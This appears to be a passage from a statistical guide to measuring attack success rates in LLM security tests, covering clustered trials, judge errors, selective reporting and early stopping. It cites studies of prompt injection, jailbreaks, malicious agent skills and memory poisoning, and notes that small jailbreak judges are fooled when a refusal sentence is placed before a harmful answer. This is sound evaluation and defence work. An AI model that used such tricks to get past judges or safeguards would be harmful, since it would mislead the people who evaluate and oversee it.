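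With paired trials, the smallest detectable difference also depends on the number of discordant pairs. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that McNemar's test at a corrected threshold of about 0.001 could detect differences of 4 to 5 points with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, assuming that 20% of pairs are discordant. Siu and colleagues instead calculate the minimum from the number of discordant pairs they observed, which makes some cells look more sensitive than they are. For example, two cells each contain 45 pairs, but the one with six discordant pairs has a listed minimum of 12.4 points and the one with 29 has a minimum of 35.

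### Small groups in two security studies

Han gives a minimum detectable difference of about 43 percentage points at 20 trials and 19 at 100, so Han treats 20-trial groups as descriptive only. Han does not state the power or the assumed rates, but the formula gives nearly the same figures for 80% power and rates around 50%, before adjusting for Fisher's test. Since Han uses Fisher's test, the true minimum at 20 trials is probably closer to 48 points.

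The rule is cautious, and some differences between 20-trial results are large enough to make it unnecessary. On Claude Code with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro and the strong label, forging the message header raised the model's compliance with the attack from 2 in 20 trials to 17 in 20. The p-value of 0.0000034 would remain significant after a correction for all 1,770 pairs.

A later check with 30 runs per group could detect a difference of about 34 points or more. The weak label lowered the rate by 10 points on one agent and 17 on the other. Both intervals include zero, and pooling the two agents gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the direction of the effect is uncertain as well as its size. Han is less cautious here and concludes that the check supports the direction but not the size.

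*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference after correction, despite 2,705 runs. The study tested whether models write safer code when they see security tests in advance or get feedback from failed ones. The runs covered only 31 tasks, and the study used the task, not the run, as the unit of analysis. For each task, it averaged the difference between two methods. A sign-flip test then reversed the signs of these averages in every possible combination and counted how often the result was at least as extreme as the real one. The smallest p-value after Holm's correction was 0.125.

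Like McNemar's test, this test has a smallest possible p-value, which is 2 × (½)ᵗ when t tasks change, all in the same direction. Tasks with no change do not count towards t. The benchmarks had 9 or 11 tasks each, so the p-value could be as low as 0.0039 or 0.001, but only if every task changed. An adjusted p-value of 0.125 could come from four changed tasks in a single test, or from six in a family of four tests.

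### "Not significant" and "no difference"

Test feedback clearly repaired some programs, so the 0.125 should not be read as evidence that it does nothing. Liang and colleagues gave one form of feedback on 465 programs and compared each with its own starting version. After feedback, 80 failing programs passed all the hidden tests, and no passing program became a failing one. These tests do not establish how large the benefit would be on other tasks.

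The same caution applies to the p-value of 0.27 for Defences A and B, because a single uncorrected test would miss a true difference between 35% and 15% in 79% of experiments. A claim that two defences perform alike needs a confidence interval for the difference between their rates that excludes every difference large enough to matter. Even if both observed rates were 25%, an interval of ±10 percentage points would take about 145 trials per group.

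In *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories change when another model reads them, none of the six tests passed the corrected threshold of 0.0083. The main effect was 0.009 on the study's scale, but even without correction, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was about 0.033. The paper appropriately concludes that the data cannot distinguish a small effect from none. It adds that detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as many observations.

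Low power does not show that an effect exists. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in essays written with AI help, attributes one non-significant result to insufficient power "rather than absent bias". With about 20 essays per group, the data are compatible with both explanations.

A useful rule from *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) is to draw a conclusion from a test only if it has at least 80% power to detect a chosen difference at the corrected threshold. That difference has to matter in practice. *Capable but Careless* instead reports power above 99.7% for the differences it observed. Power calculated this way gives no information beyond the p-value, because both depend on the same observed difference.

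### Exaggerated differences

When power is low, the observed differences that pass the test tend to overstate the true difference. Suppose again that the true rates are 35% and 15%, a difference of 20 points. With 20 trials per group, the 21% of experiments that pass an uncorrected Fisher test show an average difference of 38 points. The 6% that pass the threshold for six comparisons average 46 points, more than twice the true value. With groups of this size, the smallest difference that can pass that threshold is 35 points.

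Correction therefore makes false findings rarer, but it also makes the published sizes of real effects less reliable. The 35-point difference between Defences A and C is the smallest that could have passed the corrected test. A reader can accept that A and C differ and still expect a repeat experiment to show a smaller difference. Newcombe's interval for this pair, 11.7 to 56.7 points, is a better guide than the single figure, although it does not adjust for selecting the comparison because it was significant.

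Some papers flag significant results whose observed difference is smaller than the minimum detectable one. Siu and colleagues use a separate colour for cells with such results, and *Contaminated Collaboration* advises caution about one with p = 0.045, where the observed difference was 0.66 standard deviations and the minimum detectable one was 0.91. Such results are common because an observed difference needs to be only about 1.96 standard errors to be significant, while a true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to give 80% power. They are still significant, but the observed differences are a poor basis for predicting how well a defence will work.

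New trials give a fairer estimate, as long as testers do not choose them for their results. Liang and colleagues first ran a pilot on three tasks, chosen because the model had failed them or because feedback had something to correct, and saw large gains. They then ran 11 tasks chosen without regard to results. Feedback had something to correct in only 21 of 110 cases, and it repaired four programs.

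## Repeated trials that are not independent

The tests and intervals for single trials described so far assume that one trial's outcome has no bearing on another's. Repeated runs of the same prompt usually break this assumption, as do attacks that share an author, a target or a template. A cluster is a group of trials whose outcomes are similar because the trials have something in common. Twenty clustered trials in a table cell can contain much less information than 20 independent trials.

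### One prompt 20 times or 20 prompts once

Running one prompt 20 times measures how often that prompt works on that system, while running 20 different prompts once each measures how often a set of attacks works, if the prompts are a fair sample of the set. Both designs produce 20 trials, and the Clopper-Pearson formula gives the same interval for both when the number of successes is the same.

Suppose that 30% of the prompts an attacker might write always succeed and the other 70% always fail. If a tester picks one prompt at random and runs it 20 times, the result will be either 20 successes, with an interval of 83.2% to 100%, or none, with an interval of 0% to 16.8%. Each interval contains the chosen prompt's success rate, but neither contains 30%, the rate across all prompts. If the tester instead picks 20 prompts at random and runs each once, the number of successes follows a binomial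 distribution with a success rate of 30%, and the interval keeps its guaranteed coverage.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) makes explicit the underlying assumption that benchmark questions are random draws from an unseen "super-population". Few security benchmarks draw their prompts at random, but without an assumption of this kind, the results describe only the prompts in the benchmark.

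### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials from the same cluster. It is 0 if sharing a prompt makes no difference and 1 if all runs of a prompt have the same outcome. For binary outcomes, it equals the variance of the prompts' true success rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate.

Suppose each cluster has m trials, and each trial has variance v. If the trials were independent, the number of successes in a cluster would have variance mv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials, which brings the variance to mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in brackets is the design effect:

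design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

Suppose the 20 trials against Defence A in the example table were five runs each of four prompts, with 4, 3, 0 and 0 successes. The usual estimate of ρ compares the variation between clusters, B, with the variation within them, W. With g clusters and an observed rate p̂ⱼ in cluster j,

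B = m · Σ(p̂ⱼ − p̂)² / (g − 1)

W = m · Σp̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ) / (g(m − 1))

ρ ≈ (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

Here B is 0.85 and W is 0.125, so ρ is about 0.54 and the design effect is about 3.1. The 20 trials are equivalent to roughly 6.4 independent ones. With 6.4 trials and a rate of 35%, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 11% to 70%, compared with 18% to 57% for 20 independent trials.

More runs of the same prompts would barely help. The effective number of trials cannot exceed g/ρ, about 7.4 for these four prompts, however large m becomes. In a similar example from Miller, question difficulty is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so ρ is one third. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

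Clustering weakens a result most when every attack fails. If Defence C's 20 failed attacks were also five runs each of four prompts, and runs of the same prompt always agree, the result amounts to 0 successes in 4 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 16.8% to 60.2%. It is impossible to tell from the data which limit is closer to correct, because the formula for ρ divides zero by zero when every trial fails.

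### Why exact intervals lose their guarantee

The Clopper-Pearson coverage guarantee assumes that the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Clustering makes very high and very low counts more common than under that distribution, so the interval misses the true rate more often. With 20 trials and a true rate of 30%, coverage can fall far below the stated 95%.

| Four prompts, five runs each, true average rate 30% | Coverage of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
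|---|---|
| Independent trials (ρ = 0) | 97.5% |
| ρ = 0.5, prompt rates following a beta distribution | 78% |
| All runs of a prompt agree (ρ = 1) | 68% |

Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, Fisher's test and a bootstrap that resamples single trials also fail when trials are not independent. Bonferroni correction cannot fix this, because it requires each p-value to be valid on its own.

### Clustered standard errors

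Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for benchmarks whose questions come in groups. The formula starts from the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds the products of deviations for every pair of trials in the same cluster:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different trials from one cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The tester does not need to estimate ρ separately.

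On real results from Anthropic models, the correction ranged from slight to very large. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. That is a design effect of about 9, so the test is as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which asks each of 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. For RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

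The method needs many clusters. These tests have hundreds, but the four prompts against Defence A give only four. Their clustered standard error is 18 percentage points, compared with 11 if the trials were independent. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of about 0% to 70%. But a standard error estimated from only four prompts is very uncertain, and the 1.96 multiplier doesn't account for that. The t distribution does so with a larger multiplier, which is 3.18 for four clusters, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for 20.

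### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters with replacement and keeps all the trials in each one, as in the study of task tampering that resampled 90 cases. It suits averages and differences that have no simple formula, but it has the same problem as the clustered standard error when there are few clusters. With four prompts, there are only 35 different resamples, and on average one draw in 16 contains only the two prompts that never worked.

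| Method for Defence A (four prompts with 4, 3, 0 and 0 successes in five runs) | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wilson, trials treated as independent | 18% to 57% |
| Wilson, adjusted by the design effect | 11% to 70% |
| Clustered standard error with 1.96 | 0% to 70% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0% to 70% |
| t interval from the four prompts' rates | −31% to 101% |

The last interval rules out no success rate, which is reasonable because we can learn little about a whole set of attacks from four prompts that differ so much. If the tester had used the same number of runs to try 20 randomly chosen prompts once each, and had again seen seven successes, the interval of 18% to 57% would have been valid.

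Clusters are often unequal in size. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find, exploit and repair real software vulnerabilities. It has 40 vulnerabilities for which companies paid bounties, but these come from only 25 software systems. An agent that understands one system's code may do well on all its vulnerabilities. For unequal clusters, m in the design effect becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of trials. Suppose ρ is 0.5. If 15 systems had two vulnerabilities each and ten had one, m would be 1.75 and the design effect about 1.4. If one system had 16 vulnerabilities and the others one each, m would be 7 and the design effect 4. A bootstrap resample should draw 25 systems, each with all its vulnerabilities, because drawing the 40 vulnerabilities separately would treat those from the same system as independent.

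The right cluster depends on the question. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, changed how three benchmarks word a threat without changing the threat itself, for example by renaming a malicious tool from "DNSPoisoning" to "DNSConfiguration". They made 28,904 runs but state that these are not necessarily independent, because many share the same changed name. They therefore resampled at the level of each change, which was the tool in one benchmark and the test case in the other two.

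In the benchmark with malicious tools, giving the tools neutral names raised the attack success rate against GPT-5-mini from 36.7% to 48.3%. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did not also refuse. The cluster-bootstrap interval for the increase of 11.7 percentage points is 4.4 to 19.1. Treating the 540 runs of each version as independent would give about 5.8 to 17.5. The clustered interval is only a quarter wider, partly because it compares the same tools under both names, which removes some of the variation between tools.

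Resampling clusters accounts only for the dependence that the researcher has identified. In another benchmark, Karamchandani and colleagues gave one ordinary tool a threatening name, and success on legitimate tasks that did not use the tool rose by 5.2 points (interval 3.5 to 7.0), even though those tasks had not changed. They suggest that the model's behaviour may have drifted over time, which would affect many test cases at once. They therefore treat a fall of similar size on the tasks that did use the tool as only suggestive.

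### Authors and targets as crossed factors

Some trials are clustered in two ways at once. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) presents a defence for assistants that remember their users' preferences, meant to distinguish a real change of mind from a false preference planted by an attacker. Twelve outside testers wrote 20 attacks each, and Hossain and colleagues ran the 240 attacks against 96 simulated users. Attacks by the same tester may share a style, and attacks on the same user may exploit the same weakness, so clustering by tester alone would miss part of the dependence.

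Their solution is to draw 12 authors and 96 users separately, both with replacement. If an attack's author is drawn twice and its target user three times, the attack counts six times. They specify 10,000 repetitions and keep each attack's results under different defences paired.

The reported success rate against CAPTURE is 18.3% (44 of 240), with an interval of 14.0% to 23.1%. That interval is too narrow to have come from the crossed procedure. Even a Wilson interval that treats all 240 attacks as independent is slightly wider, at 14.0% to 23.7%. The crossed procedure resamples both authors and users, and each adds ordinary chance variation, so its intervals are wide even when neither affects the success rate. By direct calculation, the interval in that case should be roughly 10% to 27%. The paper's main security table omits these intervals "pending the crossed two-way resample", so the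 printed interval may come from an earlier method.

Twelve authors is also a small sample. The procedure can reflect the differences among these 12 people, but if none of them was an exceptional attacker, no resample will contain one.

### Reducing each cluster to one value

The simplest remedy is to calculate one number per cluster and test those numbers. Kearns did this for the healthcare agent by recording whether each attack succeeded on more or fewer models after the redesign. This method doesn't require an estimate of ρ. Its exact tests are valid even with few clusters, provided that the clusters are independent and that, if there is no real difference, each cluster's result is equally likely to go in either direction. But having few clusters limits how small the p-value can be.

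For this reason, a headline result in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) did not hold up. Kwon planted defects in eight pieces of code and ran different versions of an AI code-review system three times on each piece. A version that made one pass over the code found the defect in 14 of 24 runs, and a version that made two passes found it in 22 of 24. Fisher's test on the 24 runs per version gives a p-value of 0.017.

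Each of the four versions was run three times on each of eight pieces of code. In 21 of the 32 sets of three runs, all three runs succeeded or all three failed. For the single-pass version, the correlation between runs on the same code (ρ) is about 0.53 and the design effect is about 2.1, so its 24 runs give about as much information as 12 independent runs.

Kwon therefore applied a sign-flip test, as Liang and colleagues did, to the differences between the two versions on the eight pieces of code. The two-pass version did better on five pieces and equally well on three, which gives a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five nonzero differences. In a second comparison, between another two-pass version and an outside tool, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Neither result would have remained significant after Holm's correction for the four comparisons, even ignoring the clustering,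 since the smallest adjusted p-value from Fisher's test is 0.068.

Kwon changed the analysis after seeing the data, and so reports both sets of p-values. Other evidence also supports the more cautious reading. Three versions used identical prompts for the first pass, yet found the defect in 14, 15 and 20 of 24 runs. In the 22-to-14 comparison, six of the eight extra successes were already there after the first pass, and the second pass added only two. A follow-up would need more pieces of code rather than more runs on the same eight. Kwon estimates that it would need 12 to 25 pieces for 80% power, depending on how often the better version wins and assuming it never loses.

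A security study, *RUNTIMETICKETS* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026), shows a smaller shift. It tests a defence against malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. Before each message leaves, a program checks its recipient, content and amount against rules for the current task. The study compares this defence with a fixed list of permitted destinations, using matched pairs of malicious and harmless skills on four combinations of agent software and model.

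Attacks got through in 15.8% of runs with the fixed list, which is consistent with 6 of 38, and in none with RuntimeTickets. Fisher's test on runs gives a p-value of 0.03, but a sign test that counts each matched pair once gives 0.06. The published percentages are consistent with 11 pairs, including five in which a message got through with the fixed list but not with RuntimeTickets. Five such pairs give a sign-test p-value of 0.0625, the same as in Kwon's study.

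The two tests differ in what they count as well as in their unit of analysis. The test on runs counts messages that the malicious skill called for, in runs that finished normally. The test on pairs counts any unauthorised message that reached a recipient, including in runs that did not finish. The defence prevented every such message in the study, but the data are too few to establish its advantage over the fixed list by the test on pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.06. Its advantage over no defence is clear on either unit, with a p-value of 0.002 by pair.

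### A Bayesian model that groups similar prompts

The remedies above require the tester to know which trials belong together. That is easy for repeated runs of one prompt but harder when a benchmark contains many prompts that express nearly the same idea. Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, let a program find the groups:

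1. A language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings.
2. The program draws a possible number of groups from a prior distribution, which on average expects about half as many groups as prompts.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the prompts into that many groups by the similarity of their embeddings.
4. All prompts in a group share one success rate, with a uniform prior from 0% to 100%.
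5. The overall attack success rate is the plain average of the groups' rates.
6. The program repeats this 10,000 times and gives more weight to groupings that fit the observed successes better.

Averaging over topics instead of prompts changes what the result means, because ten paraphrases of one attack then count about as much as one unusual prompt. A benchmark designer who included ten versions of an attack because it is common would not want this weighting.

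Llewellyn and colleagues tested the statistical model on four attacks and two language models, with 25 runs per prompt. They held out some prompts and scored the model by the log probability it gave to their results, where higher is better. In all eight cases, grouping scored better than a model that gives every prompt the same success rate. The largest gain was from −567 to −97, for prompts meant to make a language model print raw terminal control codes, and the smallest was from −75 to −48, for prompts meant to make it write JavaScript that relies on non-existent packages. A single success rate is easy to beat when prompts differ, so a model with a separate rate for each prompt would have been a harder test of whether the grouping itself helps.

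Llewellyn and Gray later reported in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that the approach reduced mean absolute error by 4% to 73% on benchmarks of resistance to attack. Because this range is wide, a tester cannot assume a large benefit on a new benchmark.

The uniform priors can also distort results when there are few runs per prompt. If 20 prompts each have a single run, which fails, and the program puts each prompt in its own group, the estimated success rate is one third for every group and overall. The weighting in step 6 reduces this problem by favouring fewer, larger groups, but does not remove it. With 25 failed runs per prompt, the estimate would be 3.7% even with 20 separate groups. The model therefore suits benchmarks with many runs per prompt better than those with one.

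### Partial pooling and multiple comparisons

Hierarchical models can also share information between the cells of a table. Llewellyn and colleagues do not use theirs this way, since they fit each attack and language model separately and give every group of prompts its own rate. Partial pooling instead assumes that the cells' true rates come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. Each cell's estimate then moves towards the overall average:

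estimate = (k + sμ) / (n + s)

Here μ is the average rate and s is the strength of the pull, measured in trials. If the common distribution is a beta distribution, s equals 1/ρ − 1, where ρ is now the correlation between trials in the same cell. The pull is weaker when the cells' true rates differ more.

Suppose a defence faces ten kinds of attack, with 20 trials each and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 9 successes. The average rate is 15%. The counts vary more than chance alone would explain, with ρ about 0.085 and s about 10.8. Each estimate therefore gives about 65% of the weight to the observed rate for that kind of attack and 35% to the average. The highest rate falls from 45% to 34%, and the lowest rises from 0% to 5%.

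Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in 2012 that researchers who fit models with partial pooling usually need no separate correction for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction leaves the estimates unchanged and raises the level of evidence required. In this example, the gap between the highest and lowest rates stays at 45 percentage points, and its Fisher p-value rises from 0.0012 to 0.055 after correction for all 45 pairs. Partial pooling instead shrinks the gap to 29 points. If the ten counts had varied no more than chance predicts, the model would have pulled the estimates nearly all the way together, leaving few large differences to report by mistake. Pooling also counteracts the exaggeration that comes from picking out the largest differences in a small experiment.

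However, this protection depends on the model and its prior. Bonferroni limits the chance of a false finding whatever the true rates are, provided each p-value is valid. Partial pooling gives no such guarantee. It assumes that, before seeing the results, the researcher had no reason to expect any particular cell to have a higher or lower rate than the others. That assumption is doubtful for a table that mixes an undefended system with three defences. With only four cells, the data also provide little information about how much the true rates vary, so the choice of prior largely determines how far pooling moves the estimates.

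Partial pooling has another drawback in security, because attackers look for the weakest point. If the attack with nine successes exploits a flaw that the other nine attacks do not, their results are no reason to lower its estimate from 45% to 34%. Partial pooling works best for describing many similar cells, such as variants of one attack, with the raw counts printed alongside. A claim that one defence beats another is better supported by a planned test with a correction that does not depend on the other cells being similar.

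## Scoring errors and selection that the intervals leave out

A binomial interval, even one adjusted for clustering, covers only sampling error in the judge's labels. It is calculated as if every label were correct and the testers would have reported the cell whatever the result. Mistaken labels and selective reporting can shift a rate more than sampling error does, and running more trials reduces neither problem.

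### How judge errors shift a rate

A judge can miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes. Write s for its sensitivity, the share of successful attacks that it counts, and f for its false positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. If the true attack success rate is θ, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose that the true rates match those in the table and that a language model with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate had judged the example experiment.

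| Configuration | True rate | Expected measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70% | 66% |
| Defence A | 35% | 38% |
| Defence B | 15% | 22% |
| Defence C | 0% | 10% |

This judge lowers rates above 50% and raises rates below it, so every defence looks less effective than it is. All of the successes counted against Defence C are scoring errors, and more trials would only narrow the interval around 10%.

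Judge errors distort comparisons most when the judge's error rates differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, but the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These rates are consistent with a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Such differences occur in practice. One team found that its judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

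### Correcting a rate for known errors

Rearranging the formula gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. People label a sample of responses, which provides estimates of s and f, and the confidence interval allows for the uncertainty in both. With n trials, a measured rate p, and human labels for m₀ failures and m₁ successes, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

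[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

If the judge above had counted 3 successes in 20 trials against Defence B, the corrected rate would be 6.25%. With error rates estimated from 50 labelled failures and 50 labelled successes, Lee and colleagues' interval runs from 0% to 34%. The Wilson interval for the uncorrected count starts at 5.2%, but the corrected interval includes zero because this judge would count three or more successes in 32% of experiments even if the defence stopped every attack.

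The correction is unstable when the rate is near zero. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% wrongly counted 5 of 100 labelled failures as successes, then measured a success rate of 6% over an unlimited number of trials. The corrected rate is 1.2%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the false positive rate is 1.6% to 11.3%, and the corrected rate would be 4.9% at the lower limit and negative at the upper one. If the measured rate were 70%, the corrected rate would vary only from 75% to 77% over the same interval. Testers of a strong defence should therefore use most of their human labels on failed attacks. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then using the results to divide the remaining labels.

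A weak judge makes the corrected rate less precise whatever the true rate is, because the correction divides by s − f, which is small for such a judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against using one set of error rates for two models. On biology questions, s − f differed by about 0.3 between the two models' answers with each of two judges. Using one calibration for both models then gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. A defence can change how a model words its answers, so testers need human labels from both the defended and the undefended system.

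### Two studies of judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. One judge was a classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short grading prompt. Gao measured each judge's precision and recall (its sensitivity) against the human verdicts. Gao's figures imply that people judged 270 of the responses harmful, which makes it possible to calculate the success rate each judge would have reported.

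| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The rates range from 3% to 53% for identical responses. Gao tested only small open models and did not tune the prompt, so larger models or better prompts might do much better. The small models were also easy to mislead. Adding one sentence of refusal before an unchanged harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts, compared with 0.4% for the classifier. Such a judge could rate a defence as very effective when it only made a model apologise before complying.

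Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure, but the method depends on high recall and on a precision measured on the same data. The classifier's false positive rate works out to 16%. If only 5% of attacks actually succeeded, the classifier would report 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would lower that only to 17%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give 5%.

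Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, give a range for judge error for each attack. They ran 25 categories of attack from Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, against three models, producing about 23,000 responses. They scored the same responses with Garak's own judges, most of which follow fixed rules such as matching keywords, and with a language-model judge. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Another language model, the verifier, provided reference labels. In those 22 categories, it agreed with Garak's judges on 72% of responses and with the language-model judge on 89%.

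For each attack, Erez and colleagues print the language-model judge's rate plus or minus r, where r is the share of responses on which it disagreed with the verifier. They report ranges of up to ±33 percentage points. (Their accuracy table lists 59.5% agreement for one category, which would give ±40.5.)

These ranges show the largest possible gap between the two judges' rates, which occurs only if all the disagreements go in the same direction. In a check against 200 human labels, the verifier wrongly counted ten successes and missed four, so 7% of its labels were wrong, but its overall rate was only 3 points too high because the errors partly cancelled. The ranges are not confidence intervals, and they leave out sampling error and any mistakes that the judge and the verifier share.

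A poor judge can still produce a roughly accurate attack success rate if its false positives and false negatives cancel out. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to 1,040 responses from two Llama models, which one of the researchers had also labelled. OpenAI's moderation tool marked 58 responses (5.6%) as successful attacks and the researcher marked 48 (4.6%), but only 13 responses were marked by both.

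The tool also rated Llama-3 as significantly more vulnerable than Llama-2 (7.7% against 3.5%, p = 0.03 after Holm's correction), although the human labels showed almost no difference (p = 0.66). Of the 34 Llama-3 responses that it wrongly counted, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Holm's correction could not prevent this error, because the difference in the tool's labels was real even though it did not reflect a difference in attack success.

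### Success once or ten times in a row

The definition of success can change the success rate as much as the choice of judge can. *The Great Pretender*, by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" in all k evaluations. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The rate for one attack, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

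These drops came from randomness in the judge, which its temperature setting controls. At temperature 0, one verdict and ten verdicts gave the same rate. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the ten-verdict rate for another attack, Crescendo, from 86% to 32%.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates, but requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row biases the rates downward. A judge that recognises a harmful response 90% of the time will return ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. A majority vote over several verdicts would remove most random errors in both directions. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts repeatable, including its mistakes.

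The precision of these results is unclear because the paper's appendix describes 5,000 results, while the main text mentions a 10-prompt evaluation set. Almost all the printed percentages are even numbers, which fits 50 results per rate, from 10 prompts and five seeds. The Wilson interval for 86% would be 74% to 93% with 50 results, even before allowing for clustering by prompt, compared with 85% to 87% with 5,000.

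An attack that gets several attempts per request should be compared with a baseline that gets as many. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. Their judge counted at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts each on this model, and the best scored 88%. Its baseline had only one attempt per request and scored 31%. The judges in the two studies were not identical, but most of the apparent advantage over plain requests probably came from the extra attempts.

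### Picking the strongest attack

Suppose testers try ten attacks on an undefended agent, with 20 trials each, and each attack truly succeeds 20% of the time. If F(x) is the binomial probability of x or fewer successes, the probability that no attack has more than x successes is F(x)¹⁰. The highest count therefore averages 6.9 successes, so the attack with the most successes has an average observed rate of 34%. Its Wilson interval lies entirely above 20% in 28% of experiments, compared with 3% for an attack chosen in advance. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, this happens in 9.5% of experiments for the attack with the most successes and 1.0% for one chosen in advance.

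Statisticians call this the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse, a name that *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. It is strongest when many candidates are about equally good. An attack much better than the rest would win in almost any experiment, so its measured rate is nearly unbiased.

This bias also inflates the apparent effect of every defence in the table by the same amount. If the testers run the winning attack 20 more times against a useless defence, they should expect a success rate of 20%. Because the original rate was 34%, the defence appears to lower it by 14 percentage points. The chance that Fisher's test finds a significant reduction rises from 1.1% to 6.5%. A Bonferroni correction for the number of defences does not solve this, because the selected baseline makes the p-values invalid, and the correction leaves the 14-point estimate unchanged.

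The testers can remove this selection bias by running the chosen attack another 20 times without a defence and using only those trials as the baseline. The new rate averages 20%, and the ordinary interval is valid again. Pooling the old and new trials would bring back half the bias and raise the average to 27%.

If a fresh run is too expensive, an evaluator can instead compute simultaneous intervals for all ten attacks, which also cover the winner, as Zrnic and Fithian explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024). For a winner with 7 successes in 20, the Bonferroni correction widens the interval from 15% to 59% to 10% to 68%. Zrnic and Fithian's method gives a narrower interval than Bonferroni when few candidates come close to the winner.

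### Tuned defences, early stopping and crashed runs

Developers who tune a defence on the attacks used to test it create the opposite bias. If they test ten versions of a filter in 20 trials each, and every version truly lets through 20% of attacks, the best one will show a rate of 7% on average. This error is more dangerous because it makes the system look safer than it is. The remedy is again to test the chosen version on attacks that were not used to choose it. When there are too few attacks for a single split, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the test items many times. Each split uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and the final result is the average of the scores.

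Testers can also bias a result by stopping when it looks good. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that checking a standard 5% test at five equally spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of trials in advance, or by planning five checks at a threshold of 0.01 each. Early stopping also distorts the reported success rate. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time and the tester stops at the first success, the reported rate averages 40%.

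Many automated attacks are designed to stop at the first success. In *The Great Pretender*, one attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request until the judge accepts one. If no variation works but the judge wrongly accepts one in 10,000, the search ends in a false success 63% of the time. Scoring the winning prompt again on new responses would expose most of these false successes. Requiring ten harmful verdicts during the search, instead of one, raised the later ten-verdict success rate by 12 to 30 percentage points, because fewer borderline responses were accepted.

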